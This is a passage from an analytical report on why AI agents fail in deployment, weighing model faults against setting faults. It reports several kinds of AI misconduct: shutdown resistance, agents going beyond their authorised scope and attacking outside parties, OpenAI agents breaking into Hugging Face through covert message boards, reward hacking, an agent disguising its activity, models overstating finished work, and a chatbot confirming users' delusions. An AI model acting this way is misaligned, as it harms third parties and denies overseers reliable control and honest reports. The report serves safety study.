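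The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times. They counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately.

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Notice that complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
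| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates how often the model sabotaged anything, because a model that tried to save its work first counted as non-compliant even if it sabotaged nothing. The 1,000 runs without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%, but they don't prove that failures never happen. The clearer instructions also worked every time in over 500 runs with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

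Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Gemini was told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without a clear priority between the two. In 89% of the cases where it was notified of the shutdown and failed to comply, its written reasoning included discussion of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers see this as a risk of accidents that neither the user nor the model intends, not as strong evidence that the model has its own agenda. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and accept that resistance could return in a modified test.

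Palisade had less success with clearer wording. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, even an instruction that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" did not end the resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than the wording Google DeepMind had written. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where deployers usually put their rules, than when it was in the user's message. So two instructions that a deployer would probably consider equivalent can have different effects.

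A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the result doesn't address the main worry. In the commenter's view, Gemini did work out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and a clear order merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut. Someone replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency to stay in operation, and that the test provides no evidence of the general tendency. The commenter answered that the model would only need to think harder and notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

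Both sides accept that Gemini was trying to finish its task. The experiment shows that a deployer can resolve a conflict between instructions once somebody has noticed it. It is much weaker evidence about unforeseen conflicts, some of which an agent working alone for hours is likely to meet.

### The same setting with different models

An instruction that works on one model may have no effect on another. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system's behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding around it (such as its prompt and tools) and the context in which people use it. Scaffolding and context together are roughly what this report calls the setting. In their example, testing the model alone could not distinguish two medical assistants built on it, one that answers a question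 about drugs straight away and one that has to ask about allergies and current medicines first.

Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same 15 questions on medicine, law and technology under four sets of instructions. Two people who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. On questions that left out important details, instructions to help users check answers raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.33 with or without them. Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped from 1.25 to 0.50, but with only 12 answers in each condition this could be chance. The study measured a helpful behaviour rather than a harmful one, but it shows that a deployer can't assume a safeguard tested on one model will work on another.

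UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) compares how often different models break the rules of its hacking tests. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter as well as ability. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

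A test that AISI ran later in July showed sharper differences between models and more serious behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents built on seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet without being told to, though AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models.

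Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between Mythos and Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so agents wrongly believed they could solve it only by going out of bounds. The comparison is fair only if this error affected both models equally. The choice of model probably did make a difference, but the percentages are poor estimates of its size.

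AISI also blames its own set-up. It allowed access to the open internet, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during a run. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The set-up does not fully explain the behaviour, though, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

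Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, show that changing the setting can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, with OpenAI's filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

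OpenAI has an interest in the more flattering result, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. But both results could be right. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as inclination. A model that tried in 40% of runs and succeeded one time in six would score about 7%. A model that tried in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeded would score almost 30%, and would be more dangerous even though it was less inclined to misbehave.

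OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company acknowledges that such results are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Whether Astra behaves better than Sol therefore seems to depend on the setting, and deployers whose setting is closer to AISI's than to OpenAI's should not rely on the 0%.

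### Why nobody can divide the blame into percentages

In many cases, an agent's bad behaviour can't be split into a percentage that comes from the model and a percentage that comes from the setting. Suppose an agent does harm only if the model is persistent, meaning that it keeps looking for a way round every obstacle, and the setting is loose enough for it to find one. The table shows invented numbers of failures in 100 runs.

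| | Tight setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives up easily | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent model | 0 | 20 |

Replacing the persistent model would prevent all 20 failures, and so would tightening the setting. If each cause is blamed for the failures that would disappear without it, the model and the setting are each responsible for all 20. The failures can't be divided between the two causes, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its length, so giving half the blame to each would only be a convention.

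Real cases are rarely so strict. Suppose the numbers were 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 20 in the bottom row. One failure would happen with neither cause present, the loose setting by itself would add two, and the persistent model by itself would add one. That accounts for 4 of the 20 failures, and the other 16 occur only when both causes are present. If the last number were 4 instead of 20, the effects would add up, and it would make sense to divide the failures between the two causes. Researchers need all four numbers to tell these cases apart, and most experiments measure only two.

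An experiment can also detect only the causes it varies. Google DeepMind kept Gemini fixed and changed the wording, so any differences between versions of the test came from the setting. AISI gave several models the same challenge, so the differences it found look like differences between models. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, with and without internet access, the same incident might have looked like a problem with internet access. Likewise, if every deployer gives agents broad permissions, the choice of model will explain most of the variation in failures in deployment, even though tighter permissions might have prevented them all.

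This weakens the claim that a failure has no bearing on alignment because somebody misconfigured a permission. The misconfiguration may have been necessary for the harm, but so was a model that would exploit it. The evidence equally weakens the claim that such a failure shows a model to be dangerous wherever people use it.

It is more useful to ask whether people can more reliably change the model or its setting. Every deployer has to get its own setting right, and do so again whenever it adds a tool or switches models. A developer can improve a model once for all its users, but doesn't know how to completely remove its tendency to go out of bounds. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra still did so in a minority of AISI's tests even when the task explicitly stated its limits.

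Whether a setting is tight also depends on the model. AISI had allowed internet access in tests of earlier models because it considered the risk acceptable, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The setting had stayed much the same, but it had moved from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. This links deployment failures to advanced AI more directly than any single incident does, because a deployer whose permissions have never caused trouble may have learned only that its past models couldn't exploit them, or didn't try to.

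### Wrong goals or inconsistency

A persistent agent might do harm because it is steadily pursuing something its makers didn't want, or because it behaves erratically on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure which is more common by giving a model the same task many times. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose an agent should order 10 boxes. If it orders 14 every time, all its error is bias. If it orders 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average is correct and all its error is variance. The average squared error is 16 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

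Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true when the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy.

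Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, incidents with today's agents might be a better guide to future failures than people who worry about hidden goals suppose. But a rise in the share of error due to variance doesn't show how fast bias is changing, or that bias is harmless. If a model's squared bias falls from 5 to 1 and its variance falls from 5 to 3, the model has improved in both respects, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 75%.

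The measure is also misleading for rare but serious acts. If a run is scored 1 when the agent attacks an outsider and 0 when it doesn't, and the agent attacks in a proportion p of runs, then the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Variance therefore makes up 1 − p of the error. By this calculation, the misbehaviour of Mythos 5 in 21% of AISI's runs would be 79% incoherent, and an attack that happened in 1% of runs would be 99% incoherent. Yet the agent in AISI's most serious case kept to one plan, and when somebody publicly challenged its work, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless.

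An agent can thus be inconsistent from one run to the next and quite purposeful within a run. Behavior within a run may matter more for catastrophic risk, since one bad run could be enough. Inconsistency between runs still makes many copies of a model less likely to do the same harmful thing at once. It also lets a deployer reduce errors by averaging several attempts, at least for questions with an answer, but averaging doesn't help if an agent's first attempt deletes a database.

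The purposeful agent in AISI's test was pursuing the task AISI had set, so the incident isn't evidence of a hidden goal either. But the agent pursued that task by means nobody wanted, so the incident falls between the two possibilities that Hägele and colleagues set out to compare.

Hägele and colleagues think the goals in their own tests were well chosen, but they worry about models trained on badly chosen ones. As a model becomes more capable, its random errors and its departures from its training goal should both shrink. If that goal was wrong, the error from the goal remains and eventually outweighs the others. The prediction of accidents therefore applies least to models that companies train for approval or engagement, because the main problem with those models is the goal itself.

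### Over-reading staged tests

Most of this evidence comes from situations that researchers invented. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers reported feats such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs, and that one "sentence" of 16 signs just repeated a request for an orange.

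Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, see similar faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, uses vague theories and tends to describe models as if they had human motives. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model that it should achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that did so was arguably following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence because they think the risk of scheming should be taken seriously.

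The freedom researchers have in designing scenarios makes people more likely to read too much into the results. Anthropic says that building such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". If researchers try 200 scenarios, and a model has a 1% chance of doing something shocking in each, they have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Publishing only that transcript would show that the behaviour is possible but make it seem much more common than it is. The transcript may also leave the cause unclear. In another post, Anthropic distinguishes a model that made an ordinary mistake from one that understood the conflict with its operator and went ahead anyway. Knowing the cause would help a deployer decide whether to give clearer instructions or tighten permissions.

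The criticism applies most strongly to Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, which the researchers built to leave no good option. It applies least to Google DeepMind's experiment, which tested a mundane explanation against a dramatic one and included a control without the conflict between instructions. AISI's July incident was not staged to provoke misbehaviour, and the agents targeted real people. But AISI can't be certain when the agents realised the people were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Rerunning the challenge with the same models, a solvable task and an explicit ban on contacting outsiders would help fill in the missing column of the two-by-two table.

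## What records of everyday use show

Records of ordinary use avoid the distortions of staged tests, but they have no control group, and the companies that hold them decide who can study them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The study looked for a related effect on individuals, in which a conversation leads someone to believe, judge or act in a way they might later regret.

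### How often users hand over their judgement

The researchers looked for three kinds of conversation. In the first, the AI could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. In the second, the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, and in the third, the user leaves a personal decision to it. A transcript rarely shows what the user truly values or did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm.

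A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, on moral questions, it rated occasionally asking for the AI's opinion as mild and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance as severe. The table combines the study's results with approximate rates from a summary by Anthropic. The last column counts conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

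| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations with Claude on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to write to a partner and sent Claude's text unchanged. Claude endorsed users' existing beliefs more often than it invented falsehoods. Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along, which can happen without any misconfiguration.

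Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues call 100 million a conservative figure, because ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. The estimate assumes that other chatbots have the same rates as Claude. It also counts conversations rather than people, and some people probably account for many of them. If the risk were evenly spread, someone who had one conversation a day would have one with severe potential to distort their beliefs about every three and a half years. But someone who consults Claude every night about a supposed conspiracy might have dozens, and a programmer might never have one.

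### What users' ratings show

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering replies.

At least some of the approval was not informed. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often by saying they regretted it, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Other approval may have been informed, since somebody who struggles to write a difficult message may be glad of a draft, and patients reasonably defer to doctors. Each rating also covers the whole conversation,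 and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply.

Training on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common such replies were. Anthropic's preference model thus seems less of a problem than raw ratings would be, but it did little to reduce harmful replies.

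The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

One possible cause is that users have less to complain about as models improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially harmful and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If improvements prevent 300 of those complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the potentially harmful share rises from 5% to about 7% although the number of such conversations hasn't changed.

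### How far to trust the classifications

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is more reassuring about the general pattern than about the severe cases, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. A million conversations would include about 760 rated severe for distorted beliefs and 4,100 rated moderate. If the AI rated even one in ten of 4,100 truly moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. Other errors lower the figures, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

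The study also can't show that Claude caused anyone's beliefs. Some users already had their suspicions when they started talking to Claude, and a friend or an internet forum might have encouraged them just as much.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, although they are hardly flattering to it. The researchers published their instructions to the classifier, so other companies could repeat the study, but outsiders cannot check the ratings against the private conversations. Anthropic (2026) later let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each, without seeing the text. A Stanford University group found that over half the conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Delegating this work didn't necessarily mean giving up control of it, since people set the direction in nearly three-quarters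 of the conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced.

The pilot also showed that such findings can be fragile. Small changes in a question's wording could change how Claude classified conversations. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of chats produced misleading categories when researchers applied them to chats from Claude's users.

### Whether doctors lose skills

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars, for example, can still act on their values just as well. But lost skills matter to the theory of gradual disempowerment, because an organisation can take work back from AI only if somebody can still do it.

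The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) before and after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

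Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it. But the clinics' total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said this extra work could explain the drop.

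The results with AI are consistent with his explanation but don't settle the matter. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. A heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

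A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. The confidence intervals exclude a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although this measure could miss a decline in spotting smaller growths.

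Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study is more relevant to an organisation that wants to take work back from AI, but it doesn't show what would happen after many years of use, or to doctors who had never learned to work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

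### When staff stop relying on AI

Professionals often respond to a badly designed tool by using it less. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) draws on more than 100 hours of observing an English fall-prevention programme for older people, a review of 22 studies that followed machine learning tools over time, and workshops with 15 practitioners. It describes eleven recurring problems, seven of which, according to the paper, can lead staff to rely on the tool less or only selectively.

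Child welfare workers may need to know whether a child is in immediate danger, but their tool may predict whether somebody will report the family again in the long term. This resembles the health risk score that predicted cost instead of illness. Reinmund and colleagues say such mismatches often arise because managers' priorities, such as saving money, determine early on what the tool will predict. This supports the claim that deployers choose poor proxies. But the caseworkers noticed the mismatch and relied on the tool selectively, which counts against the idea that people then drift into obeying those proxies.

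Sometimes a tool's output doesn't reach the people it is meant for. In one case, doctors rarely received the medical histories that software produced for them because nurses were too overworked to print and deliver them. The review lists problems without estimating how common they are. It also covers trained staff who could fall back on their own judgement, whereas many of Claude's users turned to Claude because they doubted theirs.

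### When AI oversells its work

People can learn to rely less on a faulty tool only if they can see its faults. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that hide their own shortcomings. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models often skipped the trickier parts, played down problems and implied that they had finished. When the researcher asked one to reproduce a published experiment and test some further ideas, it left out substantial parts without saying so. Yet when asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it hadn't.

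The researcher blames the model's training rather than the setting, saying that graders probably rewarded work that looked complete. The researcher also reports that instructions to be thorough often failed. Other instructions eventually helped a great deal, but they slowed the work and caused new problems, so deployers can reduce the fault without fully removing it. A second AI acting as reviewer also helped, although the first AI's confident write-up sometimes misled it.

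The post is based on one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer the newest models. The researcher gave them unusually hard tasks and let them run unsupervised for a long time, and expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary coding. The researcher also admits that it isn't always clear whether a model was misaligned or just not capable enough, and sees about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, at least on comparable tasks.

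Redwood's researcher worries that companies will fix the faults that customers notice and leave those that are hard to detect. People may later hand AI safety research to models that still have these faults, and that work is often very hard to check. The researcher does not think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging work on purpose. But the same tendency could mislead the people trying to make later systems safe, which connects these everyday failures to advanced AI more closely than a bad permission does.

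Opus 4.5 also rated conversations for Sharma and colleagues. Rating one conversation is a much shorter task than those in Redwood's account, and people checked a sample of the ratings, so the criticism doesn't directly apply. It is still a reason for more human checks, especially of the severe cases.

### Which signs of gradual disempowerment are present

A failure counts as a preview of gradual disempowerment only if decisions pass to AI, people still prefer this after learning about the AI's faults, competitors have to do the same, and correction gets harder.

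In some conversations, users clearly do hand decisions to AI, as when they ask Claude what to do and send its words unchanged. The Stanford results suggest that most people don't use it this way. Redwood's account adds a less obvious way that decisions can pass to AI, in which people think they are checking the work but are checking a misleading description of it.

The ratings only partly meet the second condition. Users liked conversations in which they let the AI make judgements for them, but tended to rate them poorly once they regretted the result. Users who still approved had often adopted false beliefs without realising it. Such approval might be enough to keep a harmful product popular, but it is weaker than a settled preference for handing over control.

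None of these records shows that competition forces people to work with AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who do could outcompete people working alone, even if the AI's influence made their work reflect human values less well, but they did not test this.

Little evidence so far suggests that correction is getting harder. The Norwegian doctors worked as well without AI as before, and care staff often set unhelpful tools aside. The strongest contrary evidence concerns a small group of Claude's users. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, such as a user being unable to get through the day without the chatbot. Among conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter involved someone whose other sources of support had collapsed. Such people might find it very hard to stop, but the study looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow users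 over time.

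## Reports on the AI agent intrusions of 2026

Investigators can follow a single incident almost hour by hour, while usage records cover many conversations in little depth. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since published parts of the agents' written reasoning and the dates on which its staff noticed trouble, so outsiders can examine both what the agents chose to do and what the company decided. This makes the incident an unusually good case for checking whether people can still tell a fault in a model from a fault in its setting.

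The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

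On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced the intrusion as a "security incident", but by September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) names four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI does not blame the models alone, noting that it had been running them under reduced safeguards.

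The clearest evidence concerns persistence. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some reason for far longer than its customers can. METR says that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. The test's designers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance whether anyone can exploit a given flaw.

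The model tends to persist, but here the setting prompted it to do so. An agent would have had less reason to look elsewhere if its task had been solvable, or if it had been given an accepted way to report a broken one. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising broken tasks and stopping.

The two accounts differ slightly on reward hacking. OpenAI says the main driver was agents looking up solutions online. METR thinks they mostly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got it. They spent days trying to get round this check, the one David Spies criticised. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could have handed in their answers at once.

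The intrusion therefore depended on the agents' mistaken belief about scoring. If they had understood the scoring, they might have left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have recorded falsely high scores instead. That would have been much less harmful, but the agents would still have been cheating.

OpenAI also found signs that its training had encouraged such behaviour. In a technical report, it describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent took more control of its machine than OpenAI had intended, changed the time and received a reward. In another case, on 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on files the agent could not reach. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds.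 Unauthorised communication remained about as common overall, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

As with Cursor's coding model, the model appears to have learned a habit from a fault in its training environment. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. Its evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because it has not reported training a similar model without the broken tasks. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

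### What the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI switched off its filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It also left out other protections that its customers' products have, including instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. The monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover this test either. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but by August it already knew what to look for.

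After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while attempting ExploitGym. With the instructions and tools from one of its products, the rate could drop to less than a hundredth of the rate with a plainer research set-up. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its technical report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. If the result holds, it is strong evidence that the setting matters. But reducing the number of attackers in July by the same factor would still leave about seven of the 700. Those few agents might have achieved much less without the others' help, or they might have been enough, since a single agent found the credentials used to start the attack.

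The two models can also be compared with each other in roughly the same setting. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation and summarised it under the same title, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. This might mean that Sol was much less inclined to misbehave, or just that OpenAI ran fewer agents on it or gave them less time. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many agents ran on each model and for how long. Agents running on Sol still did harm by copying private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

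It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever intended the research model to show restraint. A LessWrong post, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just …*, points out that the attack clearly violated the company's published rules for its assistants, but that OpenAI has never said these rules cover every model it runs internally. If a developer leaves out restraint on purpose, its absence partly reflects how the developer chose to test the model. Großmann's rule about fixing a target beforehand is useful here because OpenAI's task set a narrower target, a particular piece of software to attack, and Hugging Face was plainly not part of it.

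### The rival diagnosis

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject OpenAI's emphasis on the models. Their article summarises a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, which describes the incident as a set of conventional failures in a company's safeguards. They count 64 days from the first warning, on 26 May, to 29 July, when OpenAI found the last version of the research model still running. The table combines their chronology with details from OpenAI's technical report.

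| Date | What OpenAI's staff had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run | Advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5–6 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked known weaknesses |
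| 7 July | No new finding | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the model still running | Shut down the model's family by 23 July, its training on 25 July and the remaining version on 29 July |

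Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own documents, so the company can hardly dispute the dates. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reaches much the same conclusion from the technical report. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI, stresses that employees made decisions at every step, including how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing it.

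OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the breach on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But one team had seen agents using a board in May, and responders had traced an alert to a board on 27 June. This information did not reach the people deciding whether to continue, a failure that often occurs in large organisations, with or without AI.

Some of the criticism relies on hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are bound to do things that look suspicious, and the staff on call in June may have seen many similar alerts that meant nothing. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service they were only meant to download software from.

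Nguyen and colleagues also mistakenly exaggerate the early warning. Under 27 June, they mention about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, but METR's figures are for 8 to 13 July, on a board that agents set up after OpenAI's repair wiped the earlier one. The staff on call in June could not have seen activity on that scale.

A deeper disagreement is over what the chronology proves. Nguyen and colleagues say that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions, and that calling agents "rogue" can mislead investigators. They are right that OpenAI is responsible, but knowing that isn't enough to work out what to fix. OpenAI's staff also decided how to train the model, and if that training produced a harmful tendency, the model has that tendency whoever is accountable for it. A regulator could hold OpenAI fully responsible and still require it to retrain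 the model.

### A repair that changed only the setting

The events of 5 to 8 July bear on whether people can fix these failures by changing the setting. OpenAI responded to the compromised service as it might to an ordinary break-in, by closing the known weaknesses and, on 7 July, resuming the tests with the same model. On 8 July, agents were communicating again and had found another way to the internet.

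A security team dealing with a human intruder would assume that the same person might try again. OpenAI's repair made sense if the problem was a particular weakness, but the research model went on looking for others. The company says it trained this model during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI's failure to act in May therefore left a weakness open and may also have let the model learn to exploit such weaknesses.

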